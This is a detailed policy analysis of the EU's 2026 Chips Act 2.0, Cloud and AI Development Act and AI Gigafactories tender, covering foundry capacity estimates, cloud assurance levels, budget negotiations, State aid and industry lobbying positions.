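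Bids for the AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026, then on 3 December. On 5 November, EuroHPC extended the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, because governments needed more time to commit their share. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept the December date for the larger Lot 2 projects. The extension invalidated all earlier submissions, so bidders in both lots had to submit again. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027, which now looks ambitious for Lot 1.

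Operators may buy from "any hardware providers in Europe or likeminded countries", according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, and part of the procurement "may" go to European start-ups and growing companies. Following up on the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission has also signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm so that operators can get the hardware they need. The letters indicate whose chips the Commission expects operators to use, though BTW Media points out that they are not orders or delivery guarantees.

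In the Communication, the European Commission says that the Gigafactories must be "immune to foreign interference". European operators could achieve this for a site's data and daily running, but not for its supply of American accelerators, because the US government can restrict exports.

### How much of a fab seven Gigafactories would fill

An AI Gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful AI factories. JUPITER in Germany, Europe's fastest supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, so the minimum is roughly 75,000. Suppose that all seven sites bought only European accelerators and that a European foundry made every one. The following assumptions are enough for a rough estimate of how busy the foundry would be:

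- Each accelerator contains two large dies (single pieces of silicon), as Nvidia's Blackwell models do.
- A wafer has room for 60 such dies. A die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that lithography machines can print in one piece, would allow slightly more.
- 60% of the dies work, so each wafer yields 36. This is a guess, since the foundry does not exist, but new processes often start lower.
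- A large fab processes 35,000 wafers a month, the Commission's estimate for Intel's leading-edge capacity in Ireland. A small one processes 10,000.

| | One Gigafactory | Seven Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 75,000 | 525,000 |
| Working dies | 150,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Wafers | about 4,200 | about 29,200 |
| Time in the large fab | under 4 days | 25 days |
| Time in the small fab | about 13 days | almost 3 months |

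Seven Gigafactories would thus need less than a month of the large fab's output. Even if only 30% of the dies worked, they would need seven weeks. If they bought new accelerators every five years, their average demand would be about 1.4% of what the fab can produce.

The Commission's own plan, the 25-megawatt trial, is much smaller. It would use 25,000 accelerators of one kilowatt each. The earlier estimate of about 400 wafers assumed one die per accelerator and no defects. With two dies per accelerator and a yield of 60%, the trial would need about 1,400 wafers, slightly more than the large fab could make in a day.

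The foundry's income would also be small. Industry estimates put the price of a TSMC wafer at the 3-nanometre node at around USD 20,000. At EUR 20,000 per wafer, supplying all seven sites would bring in a one-off total of about EUR 580 million, while building the foundry would cost EUR 20 to 40 billion. A Gigafactory spends billions on accelerators, but most of this goes to the chip designer and to the makers of the memory, which is produced in other fabs. Advanced packaging would add to the foundry's revenue, but the total would still be small compared with the construction cost.

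The Gigafactories are only a small part of the data centre market that the Commission wants to triple. On the same assumptions, Europe would have to install about 7.5 gigawatts of AI computing to fill the large fab for a year, all of it with accelerators from that fab. The seven Gigafactories together come to about half a gigawatt, so private operators would have to supply almost all of the demand. Neither law gives most of them a reason to choose European chips. The largest, such as Amazon and Google, design their own AI chips and have long relied on TSMC to make them.

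### The Gigafactories would open before the foundry

| Step | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Selection of the Gigafactories | Early 2027, probably later for Lot 1 |
| First Gigafactories begin operating | Second half of 2028 |
| Pilot production at the foundry | 2030 to 2033 |
| EU data centre capacity has tripled | 2031 to 2033 |
| Volume production at the foundry, if it takes two years from the pilot stage | 2032 to 2035 |
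| Gigafactories replace their first accelerators, if these last five years | From late 2033 |

The foundry can't supply the Gigafactories when they open. It couldn't supply most of the other new data centres either, since the tripling should be complete by about the time the foundry moves from test wafers to regular sales. The CADA would therefore increase Europe's imports of AI chips at first, and operators would import more if they built faster.

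This may be reasonable, because Europe gains computing power several years earlier than if it waited for its own chips. An operator that has to replace its accelerators in 2033 could become a customer of the foundry, and the dates fit reasonably well. But by then operators will have written years of software for American accelerators, and no known term of the tender commits them to switch.

European designers could be ready sooner because they can use TSMC, but their record is a reason for caution. The JUPITER supercomputer was to include a section with Rhea1, a processor from the French company SiPearl that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The chip was years late, and the section was still missing when the rest of the computer went into service with Nvidia processors in 2025. A commercial operator would not have waited for a European processor as this public customer was willing to do.

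Europe's best opportunity in the next few years is probably in less prominent data centre components, such as Infineon's power chips. STMicroelectronics has also developed a photonic chip with Amazon to connect AI servers, and plans to make it in Crolles. Data centres buy such components for their quality, even without a preference in tenders. Each new data centre would add to this demand, so the CADA may most clearly benefit European chipmakers in areas where they are already strong.

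### Whether the assurance levels cover hardware

In Annex II, the European Commission includes software in the scope of the assurance levels but writes that hardware is "outside of the scope". The servers must be in the EU at every level, but their processors can come from anywhere. A defence ministry could therefore use a level 4 service that runs on processors designed by an American company and made by a Taiwanese one.

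The supply chain requirements in the annex are about software, though descriptions of the levels can easily suggest a wider scope. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, for instance, summarises level 4 as "full supply-chain transparency and control". Providers at levels 2 to 4 must keep a complete list of their software components. At levels 2 and 3, they must also block remote functions that a foreign supplier could use to disrupt the service, have the source code of security-relevant foreign components audited, and plan how to replace those components.

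The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which it drew up for its own cloud purchases, was broader. One of its eight objectives was about how far "critical components and processes remain under EU control". The framework awarded points, so a provider could make up for foreign hardware by scoring well on other objectives. Under the CADA, a provider would have to meet every criterion for a level, so a strict rule on hardware would have left level 4 with no providers. That is a good reason for not making European chips compulsory, but it does not explain why providers need not even disclose where their chips come from. If they listed their processors in the same way as their software, the Commission would learn how dependent public services are on particular chipmakers. The security of supply declaration in the Chips Act 2.0 is of little help here, because it is meant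 for equipment that public bodies buy, and it is unclear whether they could demand one for servers they only rent.

The software rules might still restrict foreign hardware, even though chips themselves are exempt. At level 4, the provider must prove that no foreign company has effective control over the design, maintenance and further development of the software. Nvidia's accelerators need drivers and other programs that Nvidia controls, so under a strict reading, an AI service that used them would fail level 4. The same is true of AMD's and Intel's processors, which contain built-in code from their manufacturers. The Commission presumably does not intend this, since it would rule out nearly every server on the market.

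Subcontractors are a further weak point. CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), a statement by an association of European cloud providers, praises the definitions from level 3 upwards but warns of loopholes that let subcontractors avoid them. The annex counts only companies that contract directly with the provider as subcontractors, so those companies' own suppliers are exempt. At levels 3 and 4, it counts only direct contractors that may need access to classified or sensitive information, so the definition is narrower at the levels meant to be stricter. CISPE's members compete with the American companies that level 3 would exclude, but their criticism is accurate on this point.

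### Open designs and open software

The European Commission wants the research programmes under the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and the Chips Act 2.0 to develop hardware and software together. The CADA's programmes would support open cloud software, new open source foundations and AI servers with processors from the EU, while the Chips Act 2.0's programmes would support the processors themselves. The open source strategy adds design tools and RISC-V. A European AI site could in principle run entirely on open software and open processor designs.

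The software matters more than the open instruction set. A company with a new accelerator has to persuade AI developers to use it, and many of them have spent years writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's closed programming system. Open frameworks such as PyTorch make switching easier because developers can write a program once and run it on different accelerators, but each chip still needs software that connects it to the framework. If the EU paid for this work and kept it open, several European start-ups could share the result instead of each developing its own. This is the most convincing link between the three measures, and it doesn't depend on a European foundry. The funding would also help AMD and Qualcomm, though, since anyone can use open software.

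The Chips Joint Undertaking is already working to connect European chips with AI computing infrastructure. Its slides for a call on European AI hardware describe AI Factories and Gigafactories as sources of demand for European processors, which it plans to test in European computing centres soon. It aims for "competitive European capacity from chip design to complete rack systems", including the software. The slides overstate progress in saying that "the policy framework is in place", since the Chips Act 2.0 and the CADA are still proposals, but the call is a practical step that does not depend on either.

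Level 4 could create more demand for open source, because a provider can maintain an open program itself. But an open licence would not be enough, since the annex defines effective control as including the ability to "materially influence the technical evolution" of a component. Employees of American companies do this in Linux and most other large projects. A provider would probably have to show that it, or a European steward, could maintain the program alone. The strategy's plans for maintenance, forks and European stewards would help with this, but neither the strategy nor the CADA makes the connection explicit. The Commission could do so by explaining in its audit rules what a provider must prove about open source components.

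### Foreign-controlled suppliers under the two laws

The two proposals treat foreign companies very differently. The Chips Act 2.0 classifies suppliers by who owns them, and counts owners from many partner countries as domestic. The CADA classifies cloud providers by who controls them, but hardware only by where it was designed or made.

| Supplier | Chips Act 2.0 | CADA |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia accelerator, made by TSMC in Taiwan | Domestic, if the law works as intended | Not European hardware |
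| Processor from ESMC in Dresden | Domestic | European hardware |
| Chip from Nexperia's fab in Hamburg | Not domestic, if the ultimate owner counts | European hardware |
| Cloud service from the EU subsidiary of an American company | Not covered | Level 1 or 2; level 3 only if the Commission approves the United States |

A public buyer could thus award points under the CADA for a Chinese-owned company's chips but mark the same chips down as a supply risk under the Chips Act 2.0. The reverse would apply to Nvidia's chips.

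For cloud services, the CADA becomes stricter with each level. The level 1 condition on software flaws is aimed at countries like China, which requires companies to report newly discovered flaws to the authorities within two days. American providers should be able to meet it. At this level, the two laws exclude companies from about the same countries. From level 3, the CADA also excludes American companies unless the Commission approves the United States. To qualify, a country must have EU-recognised data protection, an open cloud market, and no laws that could force a provider to interrupt its service or enforce sanctions that the EU does not accept. The United States could hardly meet these conditions without changing its laws. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with which the Commission discussed its plans, are more likely to qualify.

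There are three good reasons for treating clouds and chips differently. First, a cloud provider handles its customers' data every day and can cut them off within minutes, whereas a processor usually keeps working even if its maker's government bans exports, so the customer has time to look for alternatives. Second, Europe has cloud providers that could replace American ones for many purposes, but it has no replacement for American AI chips. Third, the Commission justifies the assurance levels under the procurement agreement's exceptions for protecting public order, and it would be harder to argue that a hospital endangers public order by buying servers with American processors.

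These reasons do not justify every difference. The CADA's annexes require auditors to trace direct and indirect shareholders "up to the ultimate owners". Parliament and the Council could copy this rule into the Chips Act 2.0 to close its holding-company loophole. They could also agree on one definition of European hardware, so that a buyer would not have to apply two tests to the same chip.

### One strategy or several instruments

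The case for a single strategy starts with Intel's Magdeburg project, which was offered a subsidy but had no customers. A second chip law that again dealt only with supply would risk the same result, so it makes sense to present the new chip law together with one that expands the market for computing. The two proposals also share several tools, including a 12-month limit for permits, faster environmental procedures and grand challenges. The European Commission wants the CADA's challenges to build on those for chips, and the chip industry's alliance to advise on both. The parts can still form a single strategy even though they take effect at different times. A market that grows from 2028 could be ready for European accelerators in the 2030s, and separate laws allow one part to survive if another fails.

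However, the parts of the package hardly depend on one another. If Parliament rejected the CADA, the pilot lines, strategic projects and crisis tools of the Chips Act 2.0 would still work as planned, and the CADA's acceleration zones and assurance levels don't depend on the Chips Act 2.0 either. The open source strategy and the Gigafactory tender are going ahead without either law. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had already doubted that the supply and demand measures for chips would support each other, and the final texts contain no purchase commitment that would address that doubt. The two laws also use different definitions where they overlap.

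The second view describes the legal texts better. The measures share an aim and reinforce one another in research, chip design and software, where small sums and early customers can make a difference. But the package is not yet a strategy, because the link between data centres and the foundry depends mostly on an expectation that the market will create it, and neither law requires it.

The second phase of the Gigafactories offers the best chance to keep it. About four fifths of the EU's money for the sites would go into that phase, and the Commission could propose reserving a tenth of their accelerators for European designs that pass a performance test. On the assumptions above, this would mean an order for 52,500 accelerators. A large fab could process the wafers in less than three days, but the order would be big enough to sustain a European start-up.

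## The money: estimates of June 2026 and the EU budget talks

Most of the package, including the second phase of the AI Gigafactories, depends on a budget that the EU has not yet agreed. Press reports nevertheless attach hundreds of billions of euros to the package. Most of these sums are estimates of how much investment is needed. They are separate from the private investment that public bodies hope to attract, and both are far larger than the amount committed so far.

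In the Communication, the European Commission gives these estimates:

| Area | Estimated investment need | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | An additional EUR 120 billion | Not specified |
| Data centres | About EUR 200 billion by 2036 | Mostly private investors |
| Cloud and AI initiatives, AI Factories and Gigafactories | EUR 100 billion | Not specified |
| Open source | EUR 2 billion over seven years | Public and private sectors |

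The Communication gives no period or breakdown for the EUR 120 billion, so it is hard to judge whether the figure is reasonable. It equals about three and a half years of TSMC's investment at the 2025 rate. Open Future describes the figures as mostly "mobilisation targets", but that term is too strong for the chip figure, which has no date and nobody responsible for meeting it.

The open source estimate is much smaller, at less than 1% of what Europe spends on American cloud and software services in a single year. It is also a smaller increase than it seems. If the EU only repeated the EUR 800 million from its 2021–2027 budget, governments and companies would have to provide the other EUR 1.2 billion.

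Early commitments to a scheme for fast-growing technology companies fell far short of its target. The European Investment Bank's *Europe launches €80 billion investment alliance to scale up tech leaders* (2026), a press release from the EU's public bank, announced an effort to mobilise up to EUR 80 billion. By November, seven governments were committing around EUR 2 billion and 14 institutional investors had declared an intention to invest over EUR 8 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026). More may follow, since this was only the first round.

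### EUR 90 million in the chip proposal

In its proposal for the Chips Act 2.0, the European Commission budgets EUR 70 million for the supply chain platform, starting with EUR 30 million in 2028, and about EUR 20 million for staff over seven years. Together, these "strictly indicative" amounts come to less than 0.1% of the EUR 120 billion. The Commission writes that it can request money for the Chips for Europe Initiative 2.0 and the strategic projects only later.

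The Commission had little choice, since it can't allocate money from a budget that does not exist yet. But Parliament and the Council now have to negotiate over a leading-edge foundry, a memory fab and several design programmes without knowing how many of them the EU can afford.

The staffing plan is more worrying, because it is small whatever happens to the budget. It has 17 full-time posts, seven of which existing staff would fill. The staff would supervise strategic projects, check who owns the applicants, assess the plans of chip regions and analyse supply chains. Just under a third of the staff budget is for the competition department. Its subsidy decisions are already slow, and a wider first-of-a-kind rule should bring in more applications.

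### How the European Competitiveness Fund would work

From 2028, most EU money for the package would come from the European Competitiveness Fund. The Commission proposed the fund in July 2025 with a budget of EUR 234.3 billion in current prices, which include expected inflation. The fund would merge 14 existing funding instruments and divide its spending into four "windows". The digital window would receive about EUR 51.5 billion, and the window for defence, security and space would receive more than twice as much.

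The fund could support a technology from research to production. A chip designer might first get a grant for a prototype and later a loan guaranteed by the EU. Under a guarantee, the EU promises to cover part of a bank's losses, so the bank can lend to riskier projects. The EU sets aside only part of the guaranteed sum and counts the loan and any accompanying private money as "mobilised" investment. InvestEU, the current guarantee programme, was supposed to use EUR 26 billion in guarantees to mobilise EUR 372 billion of investment, about 14 times as much.

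Such totals call for caution because companies would have made some of the investments anyway. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors found that the EU had overstated the results of InvestEU's predecessor, partly because some of its loans had replaced other lending by the European Investment Bank.

Nobody has decided how much of the fund would go to chips. Science|Business reported that the Commission had not indicated any amount, and quoted Pierre Chastanet, head of its microelectronics unit, as saying that under the new law "money will be scarcer". The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wants at least EUR 20 billion. These are three possible outcomes:

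| EU money for chips, 2028–2034 | EUR billion | As a share of the digital window |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the research pillar of the 2023 Chips Act | 3.3 | 6% |
| The minimum DIGITALEUROPE wants | 20 | 39% |
| Ten times the research pillar | 33 | 64% |

The Commission's plan seems to require the amount in the last row, since its impact assessment says the EU's chip budget would have to grow at least tenfold. Governments are unlikely to give chips almost two thirds of a window that must also pay for AI, quantum technology and most of the EU's share of the Gigafactories. DIGITALEUROPE wants the chip budget to draw on all four windows and on Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which makes its figure of EUR 20 billion more realistic.

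Open source would be much easier to finance. Even if the EU paid the whole EUR 2 billion itself, this would be only about 4% of the digital window. A lack of attention is a more likely obstacle than a lack of money, because the strategy has no budget line of its own and small projects can easily lose out to large ones.

### The budget talks in November 2026

The EU's long-term budget needs the agreement of all 27 governments and Parliament's consent. A separate law sets up the Competitiveness Fund. On that law, Parliament's industry committee voted 61 to 13 to raise the fund to EUR 264.35 billion, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026) reported on 11 November.

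The governments, by contrast, are moving toward a smaller budget. António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, proposed a compromise that would cut the Commission's overall plan by 10%, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026). The leaders met at the end of November and failed to agree. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) describes the meeting as chaotic. They are due to try again on 17 and 18 December, according to AiSeek's *EU leaders leave €1.582 trillion budget unresolved after 12-hour summit* (2026), an automated news summary.

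Costa's figure of EUR 1.582 trillion is about 10% below the Commission's proposal, which comes to about EUR 1.76 trillion in 2025 prices. The Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034* (2026) describes a budget of nearly EUR 2 trillion, but most of the one-fifth gap between that total and Costa's figure is due to inflation.

If the Competitiveness Fund shrank by the same 10%, it would have about EUR 211 billion. That is EUR 53 billion less than the committee wants, and the difference is slightly larger than the entire digital window. Digital spending could lose more than its share, because Costa wants defence spending to rise by 232% compared with the current budget. If the fund lost 10%, but its defence window lost nothing and the other parts shared the loss equally, the digital window would fall from EUR 51.5 billion to about EUR 40 billion. The EUR 20 billion for chips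 would then be about half of the digital window.

A late agreement would also hurt the pilot lines, which have to keep paying for staff and machines. If there is no new budget by the end of 2027, the EU can continue under the old budget's spending limits, but the Competitiveness Fund can't start without its own law.

### Why State aid favours large and rich countries

National governments have provided most of the public money for chip factories so far, and this will probably continue. The EU does not reimburse them, so a country can offer only what its own budget allows.

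Nine of the eleven facilities approved under the 2023 Chips Act are in Germany, France and Italy, the EU's three largest economies. These countries account for about 93% of the publicly disclosed investment, but only about half of the EU's economic output. The German subsidy for ESMC is EUR 5 billion, a little over 0.1% of Germany's yearly output. The same subsidy would be more than 1.5% of Portugal's yearly output.

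The distribution of the facilities has as much to do with a country's size as with its wealth. Italy hosts four of them despite having one of the highest public debts in the EU. But a small country with a good site and a willing company would still struggle to match Germany's offer. If governments outbid one another for the same fab, the company benefits, but Europe gets no extra chips.

EU money for strategic projects could correct some of this, because the Commission could choose a site on its merits. The Communication also mentions the national and regional partnership plans, a part of the next budget that gives more to poorer regions, as a possible source. A government without a chip industry has good reason to prefer regional money, which it can spend at home, to a competitive fund whose chip grants may go mainly to Dresden and Grenoble. Any one country can block the budget, so the Competitiveness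 Fund's supporters have to convince even those that might get little from it directly.

Joint financing of chip research raises the same problem to a lesser degree, because Germany can match EU funding more easily than Bulgaria can.

### The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund

The Commission also wants the EU to buy shares in technology companies. It argued in the Communication that European firms depend too much on loans, which are a poor fit for risky projects because repayments start before the projects make a profit. It said that EU funds raise 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for funds in the United States and 40% for those in China.

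In June the fund was only an idea for "urgent reflection". It would make large investments in critical technologies, mainly in companies too big for the existing start-up funds. The EU budget or national governments would provide the first capital, private investors would join, and the fund would reinvest its profits. The Commission promised to consult the member states and the European Investment Bank and then present its findings, possibly with a legal proposal.

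On 25 November the Commission announced a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund together with its proposal for a Quantum Act, and said the fund would help pay for both the June package and quantum technology, according to EUbusiness' *EU proposes sovereign tech equity fund in boost for quantum research* (2026). The Commission still has to set up the fund with the bank and the governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*, cites a Financial Times report that puts the fund's size at EUR 50 billion. Kitson (2026), in *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies*, gives the same expected total and adds that the Commission wants stakes large enough to keep the companies in Europe.

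That aim makes sense for chips because a public shareholder with a large stake could have opposed a sale like Arduino's to Qualcomm, whereas a grant gives the public no vote. Shares also let taxpayers profit if a company succeeds.

But the fund is badly suited to the open foundry. The Commission wants it to invest on the same terms as private investors, partly because this avoids the rules on State aid. A foundry needs public money because private investors would not build it on normal terms, and a fund that expects a market return can't fill that gap the way a grant can. The fund would suit a chip designer or a packaging company that has good prospects but needs more capital than European investors usually provide.

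The EUR 50 billion should not be added to the Competitiveness Fund either, because the Commission named that fund as the preferred source of the equity fund's first capital. A euro spent on shares might therefore no longer be available for grants. In *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, Gupta (2026) doubts that the rest of the money will arrive, arguing that the EU delivers when it buys something itself or guarantees a market but falls short when it relies on private money.

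### What other countries spend

Large chip programmes elsewhere differ so much in form that the totals are only roughly comparable:

| Country | Programme | Amount | In EUR billion, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Factory grants under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act | USD 39 billion | 34 |
| China | Third national chip investment fund, 2024 | CNY 344 billion | 43 |
| Japan | Support for chips and AI until the 2030 financial year | JPY 10 trillion | 59 |
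| South Korea | Support package of April 2025 | KRW 33 trillion | 20 |

China's fund buys shares, and the country also has two earlier funds and many local ones. Much of South Korea's package consists of low-interest loans, which cost the government far less than their face value. The American figure leaves out a tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025 for factories whose construction starts by the end of 2026. For a factory with USD 20 billion in eligible costs, the credit is worth USD 7 billion, more than the USD 6.6 billion grant that TSMC received for its Arizona site.

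The EUR 3.3 billion for the EU's research pillar is very small beside these programmes, but it excludes national subsidies, so the comparison is unfair. Germany's support for ESMC alone is larger than the entire pillar. Europe's main disadvantage is that 27 governments decide separately, whereas Japan could put a large part of its money into a single company, Rapidus.

The Commission estimates that a leading-edge foundry would cost EUR 20 to 40 billion. If it cost EUR 30 billion and the public paid half, as in Dresden, it would need EUR 15 billion of public money. If the EU paid all of that from the EUR 20 billion DIGITALEUROPE wants, it would have only EUR 5 billion left for pilot lines, design, memory and packaging over seven years. If national governments paid half of the public share, the EU would pay EUR 7.5 billion, which is feasible but still more than twice the whole research pillar.

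### Too little money, or too much badly spent

Supporters of more funding point to production costs. DIGITALEUROPE writes that making chips is 15–30% more expensive in Europe than in rival locations, so a European fab needs support just to compete on equal terms. Its members would receive some of that support, but the Commission's own cost figures are consistent with this. Spending too little on each project is also a risk, because a fab with half the necessary machines does not produce half as many chips at the same unit cost. The Commission cites an International Monetary Fund proposal to treat investment in digital innovation as a European public good and finance it jointly, which would spread the cost more fairly than State aid does.

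The opposite worry is that more money would make bad decisions bigger. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked the Commission for a better analysis of this risk, but the Commission largely did not provide one. A government that has promised a fab finds it hard to withdraw when customers fail to appear, and the cost disadvantage continues after the fab is built. If several regions subsidise the same kinds of chips, prices fall and the new plants need still more support. Packaging is cheaper. The EUR 15 billion for the foundry could instead pay half the cost of nine packaging plants like Silicon Box's in Novara.

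The case for more money is convincing for pilot lines, design and packaging, where the EU can buy something useful with a few billion euros and stop if it does not work. For the foundry, the size of the budget matters less than the conditions for paying it out. The United States tied its grants to construction and production milestones, so when Intel fell behind, most of its USD 7.9 billion award was still unpaid. In August 2025 the US government used the remainder to help buy a stake of about 10% in the company. The EU could set similar milestones and also require binding customer orders before it pays.

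## June to December 2026: reactions and negotiations in Parliament and Council

The Chips Act 2.0 was still at an early stage in Parliament and the Council by the first week of December 2026. Neither institution appeared to have settled its position, so the most detailed demands for changes came from industry associations. Many of them had welcomed the proposal in June but had raised long lists of objections by the autumn.

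### The first reactions

The Associated Press's launch-day story, carried by ABC News as *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative to boost chips, cloud and AI* (2026), traces the package's urgency largely to the United States. It reports that Microsoft cancelled the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the Trump administration sanctioned him, which led to fears of a "kill switch" in American technology. Microsoft has denied that it ever stopped serving the court.

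The story quotes Virkkunen but no official from Washington or Beijing. The United States has reason to object to the CADA's limits on American cloud providers, and China to the ownership test in the chip law.

The chip and electronics associations welcomed the proposal. SEMI (2026), which represents chipmakers and their suppliers worldwide, called it "a major step forward" on the day Commission officials presented it at SEMI's own policy forum. The Global Electronics Association was particularly pleased with the support for printed circuit boards and their assembly, for which it had lobbied for years (Read, *Global Electronics Association Commends the European Commission for Strengthening Technological Sovereignty*).

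Trade unions were more guarded. IndustriAll Europe, the federation of industrial unions, wants clear conditions on public funding so that the money protects the whole value chain and fair working conditions in Europe. The chip proposal partly meets this demand by requiring companies that seek technology initiative status to commit to training workers.

### Parliament's debate of 16 June

MEPs debated the package in Strasbourg 13 days after its publication. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, reports that Parliament generally welcomed it and that speakers from across the political spectrum called for consistent implementation and enough investment. AK Europa cites the US sanctions against the court's judges and a US export ban on powerful Anthropic AI models as examples of Europe's dependence.

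The members disagreed more about public purchasing. Elisabeth Grossmann, a Social Democrat, welcomed the preference for European cloud services in sensitive contracts. Alexandra Geese, a Green, complained that the package lacked "clear guidelines for European solutions in public tenders". Her criticism applies more to chips, where the supply declaration would be voluntary at first, than to cloud services, where the CADA sets minimum assurance levels.

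Geese also warned that the CADA must not become a "free pass" for data centres without sustainability rules. The Commission's new rating scheme for data centres, part of the energy roadmap, would make their environmental performance easier to compare. It would not limit how many data centres companies build, so it addresses only part of her concern.

### The Council's working party and Germany's doubts

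Ireland took over the Council presidency in July and planned several meetings on the Chips Act 2.0 that month in a working party, where officials from the member states go through a proposal before ministers decide. The presidency is aiming for adoption in the second quarter of 2027, according to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Chip-Verordnung 2.0* (2026). This paper from the state government to the state parliament is dated 3 August and includes an assessment that the federal economy ministry wrote on 23 June.

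The ministry supports the proposal overall. It considers the 12-month limit for permits useful if the authorities have enough staff, and it wants priority-rated orders to be available in an emergency. Its main doubt is how far the demand measures can go, and it expects the Council to discuss this in depth.

The doubt is partly legal, because the EU can only pass laws for which its treaties provide a basis. The Commission relies on two treaty articles:

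| Treaty article | Used for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 173, on industry | Research pillar, including the grand challenges, demand forum and innovation procurement | Cannot harmonise national laws |
| Article 114, on the single market | Factory and crisis pillars, including the supply declaration in tenders | Must serve the working of the single market |

A forum where chipmakers meet their customers should raise no legal problems under Article 173, but a binding purchasing quota probably would. Members who want stronger demand measures would therefore do better to put them in the part of the law based on Article 114.

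Both treaty articles also exclude tax measures and provisions on workers' rights. The Chips Act 2.0 is therefore poorly suited to delivering much of what the unions want, or the tax incentives that industry associations are asking for. Unions could instead seek conditions in the rules of the funding programmes, and national governments can already offer tax breaks, subject to State aid rules.

The ministry understated the crisis powers in the draft Chips Act 2.0. It writes that the act does not extend existing powers and only adds a voluntary platform for supply chain data. But the draft would also allow mandatory information requests during an alert and orders to hold stocks, and it would require some plants to join the platform. The ministry may have relied on a passage in the explanatory memorandum that wrongly limits the information requests to a declared crisis. Governments that rely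 on the same passage could agree to these powers without knowing it.

The government of Baden-Württemberg considers a leading-edge fab important for Europe, but insists that such projects become profitable in the medium term and not need permanent subsidies, even from the EU. It also notes that Germany, which pays almost a quarter of the EU budget, wants to cut the Commission's spending plan across the board. Germany has gained more than any other country from the 2023 Chips Act, but national subsidies paid for its factories, so a smaller EU budget would hurt it less than it would hurt countries that cannot afford such subsidies.

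France also doubts that the foundry has enough customers. Germany and France could not block the law by themselves, because a blocking minority normally needs at least four governments. But the Council is unlikely to keep the foundry as the law's "highest priority" if both countries want to weaken it.

Germany's states have reason to worry that they will be asked to help pay for subsidies. Baden-Württemberg reports that the federal government repeatedly asked it and other states to pay a significant share of those under the 2023 Chips Act. The Bundesrat, through which the states take part in federal legislation, was due to discuss the new proposal on 25 September.

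### What the chip industry wants changed

DIGITALEUROPE published its demands on 13 July. Its members include American companies such as Microsoft and Google, so its views also give some indication of what American technology companies want from the law. SEMI Europe's *Position Paper* (2026) followed in September with nine recommendations. The main changes they seek are:

| Provision | The Commission's draft | Change sought |
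|---|---|---|
| Article 2(10), first-of-a-kind | Covers plants, equipment, materials and the last stages of design | Add product development (SEMI Europe, DIGITALEUROPE) |
| Article 2(31), domestic companies | Tests who owns and controls a supplier | Test only the EU company and its direct parent (SEMI Europe) |
| Articles 16 to 18, strategic projects | The Commission chooses priorities after consulting the member states | Mandatory consultation of industry, and a decision within three months (SEMI Europe) |
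| Article 21, permits | At most 12 months | Six months (SEMI Europe) |
| Article 30, supply declaration | Buyers may request one and give it a small weight | No extra paperwork (DIGITALEUROPE) |
| Article 32, risk-prone sectors | The Commission could order second suppliers or stocks | Second suppliers compulsory only in exceptional cases (DIGITALEUROPE) |
| Article 34, supply chain platform | Open to domestic companies | Open to all chip plants in the EU (SEMI Europe) |

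Chipmakers invest mostly in building and running fabs, but SEMI Europe argues that makers of equipment or materials can spend more on developing their products. A subsidy rule designed for factories therefore leaves out much of their spending. This description of the business is fair, but governments can already support research under other rules. Some European equipment makers are also very profitable, so a broad exemption could subsidise work they would do anyway.

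SEMI Europe also wants Article 2(10) to name mature chips and packaging. The preamble already covers them, but it only helps courts interpret the law. Naming them in the article would help governments that hesitated to subsidise mature-chip and packaging plants under the 2023 Chips Act.

SEMI Europe wants to change the ownership test for domestic companies, arguing that companies which invest, manufacture and create jobs in the EU should not lose access to projects because of their ultimate shareholders. Under this change, Nexperia would probably count as domestic because its direct parent is a Dutch holding company, even though it belongs to China's Wingtech. The draft already has a loophole of this kind, which the amendment would make the general rule. SEMI Europe also wants "appropriate security-of-supply safeguards" but does not describe them.

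The association has a stronger case on the supply chain platform. If every chip plant in the EU could join, it would have data from Nexperia, whose problems the platform should have been able to predict. Parliament and the Council could accept this change and still apply a strict ownership test to subsidies and special status.

DIGITALEUROPE supports the current definition of "domestic" because it includes partners with a trade agreement, a customs union or a chip partnership with the EU. It does not mention the procurement agreement, through which American and Taiwanese companies most clearly qualify. Given who DIGITALEUROPE's members are, it presumably left this out for brevity. SEMI Europe points out that the draft's provision on chip partnerships refers to Article 49, on the industrial alliance, when it means Article 47, on international partnerships.

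**Deadlines.** According to SEMI Europe, the relevant procedures take 10 to 12 months in the EU, six in the United States and China, and one to three in South Korea and Taiwan. These figures come from companies and should be treated as rough. An industry interviewee in the Commission's evaluation gave six months for South Korea and Taiwan. Europe is slower in both accounts, but a six-month limit would be enough to catch up with South Korea and Taiwan only if the interviewee's figure is right.

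**Costs.** SEMI Europe cites a 2026 study by ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, on how much more chipmaking costs in Europe than in East Asia:

| Type of production | Extra cost in Europe |
|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing overall | 15–30% |
| Advanced packaging | 15–20% |
| Packaging and testing ("back-end") | 55–60% |

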